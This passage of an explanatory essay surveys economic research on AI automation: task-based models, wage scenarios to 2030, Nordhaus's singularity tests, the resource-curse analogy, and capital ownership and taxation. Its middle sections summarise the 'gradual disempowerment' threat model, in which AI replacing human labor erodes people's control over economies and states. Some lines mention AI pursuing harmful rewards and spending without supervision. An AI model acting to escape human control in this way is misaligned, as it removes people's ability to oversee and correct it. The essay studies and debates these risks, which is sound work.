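AI might instead take over research while people continue to do most other work. Higher output would then lead to more ideas through machines instead of people, and those ideas would raise output further. Whether this feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implying that 1% more research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of a percent. The extra output then funds a third of a percent more research, which adds another ninth of a percent to technology, and so on. These gains add up to one and a half times the initial gain, so long-run growth would be 50% faster but would still depend on population growth.

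But the temporary boost could be large. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human ones. The total capacity of those chips has been doubling about every ten months. Feedback also seems to be much stronger in some fields. The same calculation gives about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for AI software. Any field above 1 would grow explosively if its progress depended only on its own research. The boost could be smaller, though, because experiments may have to run one after another and researchers may need data that only a growing economy can supply.

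Trammell and Korinek expect that automating research alone would leave workers with a positive share of income. It may affect Kaldor's facts mainly by speeding the arrival of machines that can automate everything else.

### Automation one task at a time

Full automation is an extreme case, and most recent work studies how an economy might reach it. In a task-based model, output requires many tasks, each done by people or by machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version in *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, automation moves tasks from workers to capital, while innovation creates new tasks, such as web development, that people do better at first. They call these effects displacement and reinstatement.

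Automation can displace a lot of labor while adding little to the economy. If a machine that costs $99 replaces $100 of labor, workers lose $100 and the economy gains only $1. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". According to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 estimates imply that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but replaced only about half of the automated ones from 1987 to 2017. This change fits the timing of the fall in the US labor share fairly well. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70% of the change in the US wage structure since about 1980 to falling relative wages among groups that did routine work in quickly automating industries. That estimate concerns wage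 differences between groups, so it doesn't measure how much automation lowered the labor share.

New tasks can protect the labor share only while people have some advantage at them. As Trammell and Korinek point out, human abilities are finite, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use a similar model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) to explain how a century of automation could have left Kaldor's facts intact. In their model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the ones that still need people limit output. When machines take over half of these tasks, the same workers divide their time among the other half, and each task gets twice as much labor. Automation therefore acts like labor-augmenting technology, the kind that balanced growth requires.

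If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2% a year, as long as capital grows fast enough. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks takes about 70 years. Workers do fewer kinds of work over time, but the labor share stays stable because the tasks left to them are bottlenecks that rise in value. A stable labor share is therefore not evidence that little automation has happened, and it isn't guaranteed to continue, because the pattern lasts only while some tasks remain for people.

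### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study what happens if automation moves faster than that. In their model, wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. Workers stay scarce as long as the amount of capital per task that machines can do is at least as large as the amount of labor per task that only people can do. If automation gets too far ahead, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need, and some go back to competing directly with machines on tasks that machines can do.

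Suppose an economy has 8 units of capital and 2 of labor, that a unit of either does the same amount of any task it can do, and that the elasticity between tasks is again 0.5. As the share of tasks that machines can do rises from 30% to 55%, the wage rises from about 1.9 to 2.6. It then falls to 2.0 at 70% and 1.0 at 80%, the same as a unit of capital earns, and further automation leaves it there. Output rises from 3.9 to 10 as the share goes from 30% to 80%. With 38 units of capital, workers would not have to compete with machines until 95% of tasks were automatable, so heavy investment delays the fall in wages.

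Korinek and Suh compare ordinary automation, which never finishes, with full automation after 20 years and after 5. In the model's full-automation scenarios, wages first rise, then fall and stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, because at today's level of automation, more of it still makes workers more valuable. They are less sure how low wages would end up, because economists can't use past data to separate how productive workers are from how much weight their work has in production. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling both numbers would fit the historical data equally well, yet imply a wage four times higher after full automation.

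### Three scenarios to 2030

Korinek and Charles Jones worked with three co-authors on the 2026 scenarios paper, which the research institute of the AI developer Anthropic published in September. It covers only AI's effects on cognitive work, such as management, professional and office jobs. These are its results for the start of 2030:

| Scenario | Share of all tasks done with AI | GDP growth | Labor share | Average wage, compared with no AI |
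|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 2.0% | 60.0% | – |
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | 59.4% | +0.7% |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | 56.1% | +2.1% |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | 45.2% | +9.7% |

Both scenarios start from a labor share of 60%, a conventional value that is higher than the official business-sector figure. In the modest scenario, AI replaces people in half of the work it is used for and helps them with the rest, and one new human task appears for every two that AI automates. In the extreme scenario, AI replaces people in 90% of the work it is used for, and no new human tasks appear.

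In the extreme scenario, both regularities break by 2030, while people still do most of the economy's work. GDP is 32% higher than without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5% higher, so nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, other workers earn 34% more, and unemployment reaches 12%. The average wage also depends on how quickly investors can supply more capital. If supply responds a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage ends up 9% below its level without AI.

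The scenarios have no probabilities attached. They leave out advances in robotics and most of the ways AI research could speed up further automation, which would tend to make growth faster. They also leave out financial crises and political reactions, which could easily make it slower. Growth of 15% in one year could also be a temporary burst.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for signs of an approaching break in the data. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, simulates an economy in which the elasticity between capital and labor is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Growth is slow for decades, then goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. He treats growth above 20% a year as the singularity, and in the simulation it arrives when the capital share reaches about 80%. He then checks US data for six signs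 that the economy is on such a path:

| Sign | Result | Evidence in the 2017 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Unclear | Close to one |
| Rising productivity growth | Failed | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Rising capital share | Passed | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital-output ratio rising ever faster | Failed | Falling slowly since 1960 |
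| Rising share of information technology in capital | Passed | More than a century from dominance |
| Fast productivity growth that official statistics miss | Failed | No broad speed-up outside information technology |

An online discussion of the paper, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists falling capital prices and accelerating wages in place of the elasticity and mismeasurement tests. The two substitutes also failed, because capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly and wage growth was slowing. Nordhaus published the journal version in 2021. In its introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, he tentatively concludes that the singularity "is not near" and offers the tests as a source of early warning signs.

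Trammell and Korinek report that an update to 2025, still in progress, leaves Nordhaus's conclusions unchanged. The figures for 2026 don't clearly overturn them either. US productivity growth sped up in the third quarter, but one quarter is far too short a period to establish an acceleration. The capital share of the business sector was about 47% in the second quarter, up from 36% in early 2000. It rose by an average of 0.42 points a year, slightly slower than the trend Nordhaus projected. At that rate, the share would reach 80% soon after 2100. At the faster pace since late 2022, about 0.9 points a year, it would reach 80% in the early 2060s, but at least some of that recent rise came from prices increasing faster than pay.

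The 80% threshold is also specific to Nordhaus's simulation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth passes 15% when the capital share is only 55%. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, which discusses an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper, noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible. Nordhaus's model has a high elasticity from the start, so the economy moves toward the break over decades and economists have time to see it coming. If AI instead changes the elasticity, by learning to do tasks that machines could not do before, data from before the change are of little use for predicting when it will happen.

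Trammell and Korinek similarly write that if AI automates its own development, the theory predicts very little advance warning in ordinary economic data. The absence of visible effects therefore can't rule out a sudden change.

The 2026 scenarios show how small AI's early effect on the labor share could be. Korinek and colleagues estimate from data on AI use that by mid-2026 AI could help with tasks that make up 14% of the economy's work, and that people used it for about a tenth of these, or 1.4% of all work. Under their model, even if AI replaced people in 90% of that 1.4% and no new tasks appeared, the labor share would fall by less than one percentage point. The official series fell by almost that much in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The three scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates and diverge almost entirely after 2027. The 1.4% would have to rise about twentyfold by the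 start of 2030 to reach the extreme scenario, and that rise should appear in surveys of how firms use AI before it appears in the labor share.

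## Does the labor share keep economies and states serving people?

In the simplest model of full automation, wages keep rising while the labor share falls toward zero. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives workers a reason to object even if their wages rise. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they can't run without them. Once machines do the work, people could lose their influence over both, even if they are well off at first.

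### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for how far a system gives people what they want, whether that system is an AI model or a whole economy. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems depend on human labor and thinking.
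3. If AI replaces that labor and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to control the rest.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

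Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. Kulveit and colleagues write that labor's share has stayed close to 60% for over a century, and they identify this as one of Kaldor's facts. Firms pay people to produce things, and decide what to produce based on what people buy. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and households lose much of their influence over what the economy produces unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

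The claim that labor's share has been stable for a century is too strong. The cited data series begins only in 1950, and the official business-sector share has fallen by 11 points since 2000. But the argument requires only that labor's share be large, and an economy that pays half its income to workers still depends heavily on them.

States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing armies. Even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that constraint and the threat of revolt. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such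 an ideology.

None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and armies face similar pressure. People may also stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines harder to do without. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits lobbying against limits on it.

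Some remedies could make the problem worse. If a government supports everyone with taxes on AI companies, citizens depend on its payments, but it no longer needs tax revenue from their earnings.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. They don't fully explain how the second outcome would come about. People who own land and energy companies would gain from higher prices, so for this to happen they would first have to lose their property or their control of the state.

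The paper describes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are or how fast they would operate. A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is fair, but the first paper's argument would still hold if progress stopped after AI became cheaper than people at most work.

### Labor share, wages and total income

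The argument can easily confuse the labor share with the level of wages, or with the share of income that people receive from all sources, including capital and government payments. The simple model shows how far apart these can move:

| | Year 0 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 67% | 7% |
| Wage | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Share of all income that people receive, if people own every machine | 100% | 100% |
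| The same share, if half of the machines' income stops reaching any person | 100% | 54% |

A low labor share doesn't by itself make people poor. By year 20, a tax of about 5% on the machines' income would raise as much as all workers earned in year 0. But people lose leverage, because a strike by workers who produce 7% of output does little damage. People would live mostly on what they own and what the government pays them, and both depend on others respecting their claims. The total in the third row also doesn't show how unequally people share the income, since it would still be 100% if one family owned every machine.

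In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the labor share "gradually tends toward zero" while people live on capital, redistribution or a universal basic income. They suggest that statisticians measure an AI share of GDP, separate from labor and capital. But whatever an AI system earns today belongs to its owner and counts as capital income, so the new figure would be informative only if it showed who decides how to spend the money. Some of their other proposed measures come closer to showing this, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision.

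Their remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to fund redistribution and subsidize human work. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces output, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind those that don't. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for individual people's interests, and research on how to keep a whole society aligned. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

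### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues briefly mention oil states as governments that can manage without taxpayers. Drago and Laine (2025) build their central argument on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income from a resource. The resource curse is the tendency of such countries to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government.

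According to Drago and Laine, governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power through votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they make its citizens more productive, while one that lives on oil sales needs little more than a way to export the oil. AI income could work like oil income because producing it takes enormous capital, a few companies and states control it, and it doesn't depend on most citizens' skills.

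Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Some critics reply that people will always want humans for certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may still want human teachers, but governments would have little reason to fund the schools.

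Some of their cases fit the theory better than others. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth $24 trillion, yet nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are still in the ground and bring in no revenue, and the World Bank, in the passage that Drago and Laine quote, blames conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

They also compare two countries with more similar incomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made the comparison, argue that rulers provide welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine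 doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

Norway is Drago and Laine's main exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its citizens are among the richest and happiest in the world. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

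Norway is also a counterexample to the warning sign that Drago and Laine propose. They write that the curse is taking hold when a government's revenue looks more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo than that of the average rich country, which got 11.5% from corporate taxes in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Congo gets about a third from mining. Their dependence is similar but their people live very different lives, so the source of a government's revenue is a poor guide to how it treats people.

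Drago and Laine group their remedies under three verbs:

- **Avert.** Better defenses against pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI would remove the strongest excuse for putting AI under the control of a few people.
- **Diffuse.** Developers should favor tools that make workers more productive, to keep people economically useful for longer. Later, each person would have an AI agent that reflects their own judgment and earns them an income.
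- **Democratize.** Governments should reform campaign finance, fight corruption and speed up courts and legislatures. They should also prepare ways to share AI's benefits, such as a public fund that owns stakes in automated companies and pays citizens directly.

They accept that tools that augment people will help only for a while. Their longer-term plan amounts to spreading the ownership of capital, because an agent that earns money for its user is capital, just as a machine is. Someone who can afford a thousand agents would still earn more than someone with one.

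### What oil does to governments

Political science research partly supports the analogy. Ross's (2013) review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The review also links petroleum to the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the link between natural resources and authoritarian rule in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Many earlier studies compared countries with each other, so differences in history or culture, rather than oil, could have explained the results. Haber and Menaldo looked at how each country changed as its dependence on resources rose and fell, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil and minerals undermined democracy or held it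 back.

Causation could also run in the other direction. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who concluded that conflict and weak institutions make countries dependent on resources. For example, a civil war may drive out manufacturers and leave a country more dependent on oil, because oil fields can't move.

*The Big Oil Change*, by Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross, reexamines Haber and Menaldo's data. It concludes that the two might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s took over oil income that foreign companies had kept. This fits the theory well, since oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government receives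 the money. But splitting a long record at a chosen date makes a pattern easier to find, so the paper doesn't settle the dispute.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI on a government would depend on whether it receives the income. A country that buys its AI services from foreign companies could lose its wage taxes and gain little in return, which is a different problem from the resource curse. Their finding is about whether autocracies become democracies, so it is much weaker evidence that established democracies would stop serving their citizens. But no oil state has been able to replace its army and civil service with machines, so their record could understate the danger from AI.

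### Could people own the machines?

If people owned the machines, they would not need wages. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, show how far current ownership is from that. They report US Gini coefficients (0 when everyone has the same amount, 1 when one person has everything) of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half holds about half of its wealth in real estate, and ordinary houses would gain little value from automation.

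Until now, capital accumulation has tended to limit the inequality it causes, because it lowers the return on machines and raises wages. Trammell and Patel argue that this correction ends when machines no longer need workers. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the income Gini might settle around 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich continued to save more and find better investments, the gap would keep widening. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment that makes their cheap labor more productive.

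In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks the labor share is unlikely to reach zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly in every task, or capital would have to outgrow labor income forever. The second would require machines to always earn enough to cover their loss of value and still pay savers the 3 to 5% a year they might demand. If an AI chip loses 30% of its value each year because better ones come out, it has to earn about 35% a year to be worth buying. Rapid progress in AI makes this harder, so the capital share might stop rising at 60, 70 or 80%.

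Albrecht's long-run equilibrium leaves out continuing technological progress, which keeps new investment worthwhile in the models of full automation. But if he is right, his argument is a serious objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*. An economy that still paid workers 20 to 40% of its income would still need them, and they would keep some of their leverage.

Owning capital may also give people less security than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, asks in *Dos Capital* why human property rights should survive in a world of far more capable machines. If AI systems are allowed to own property, those that invest best will end up with most of it, but forbidding them to own it makes it hard for them to do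 business.

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, would restrict or ban AI ownership of assets. Such a law would help keep income in human hands, but only while people controlled the government that enforced it.

### Could voters tax them?

Taxes could spread the income from machines without changing who owns them, but today's tax systems depend heavily on human work and spending. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood 2025) describes two stages of this problem. In the first, as AI begins to displace workers, governments could rely mainly on taxing consumption, since people still buy things even if they no longer earn wages.

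In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources, so human consumption becomes too small a tax base. Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing AI at this stage as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less to reinvest, so the right rate depends on how much they value future income. In a shorter version, *The future of tax policy* (2026), they add that governments should distinguish AI services sold to final users from AI that firms use as productive capital.

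Trammell and Patel argue that a highly progressive, worldwide tax on capital or its income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that such a tax hurts workers as long as their labor still matters, because investors respond by building fewer machines, which makes workers less productive. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Albrecht is writing about the period when labor still matters and Trammell and Patel about the period after it. Taxing capital heavily too early would reduce wages, but if governments wait until few people work, voters may no longer be able to make owners pay the tax.

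Mowshowitz stresses the second danger. If voters kept real control, he expects they would redistribute a great deal, and a very small tax could make everyone rich by today's standards. But he doubts they would keep that control once they were no longer a source of economic or military power, and redistribution would then be a form of charity.

### Could institutions outlast the need for workers?

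Norway's experience suggests that good institutions can survive when a government gets much of its money from something other than its people's work. Retired people live largely on savings and public pensions, and democracies still spend heavily on them because they vote. But retirees live among workers who expect to retire under the same rules, and Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

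Drago and Laine reply that incentives prevail in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who argues that farming pushed almost all societies toward hierarchy, while industry rewarded states that educated and freed their people. They also cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that states must adopt whatever structure lets them compete. For example, scarce bronze weapons favored small warrior elites, and cheap iron later favored mass armies and spread power more widely. These examples show that values can follow technology over long periods, but not how long an established democracy could resist or whether voters could use that time to write new rules.

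Governments have written such rules before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state, the modern income tax, estate and wealth taxes, and value added tax as responses to major economic shifts, some of them belated. Governments and employers still depended on workers when each was introduced, so voters kept their bargaining power despite any delay. With AI, voters might lose that power if governments wait. That is a reason to start a public investment fund early, even a small one, since it can buy shares at market prices without lowering the return on new machines. A consumption tax like the one Korinek and Lockwood suggest for the first stage could finance it.
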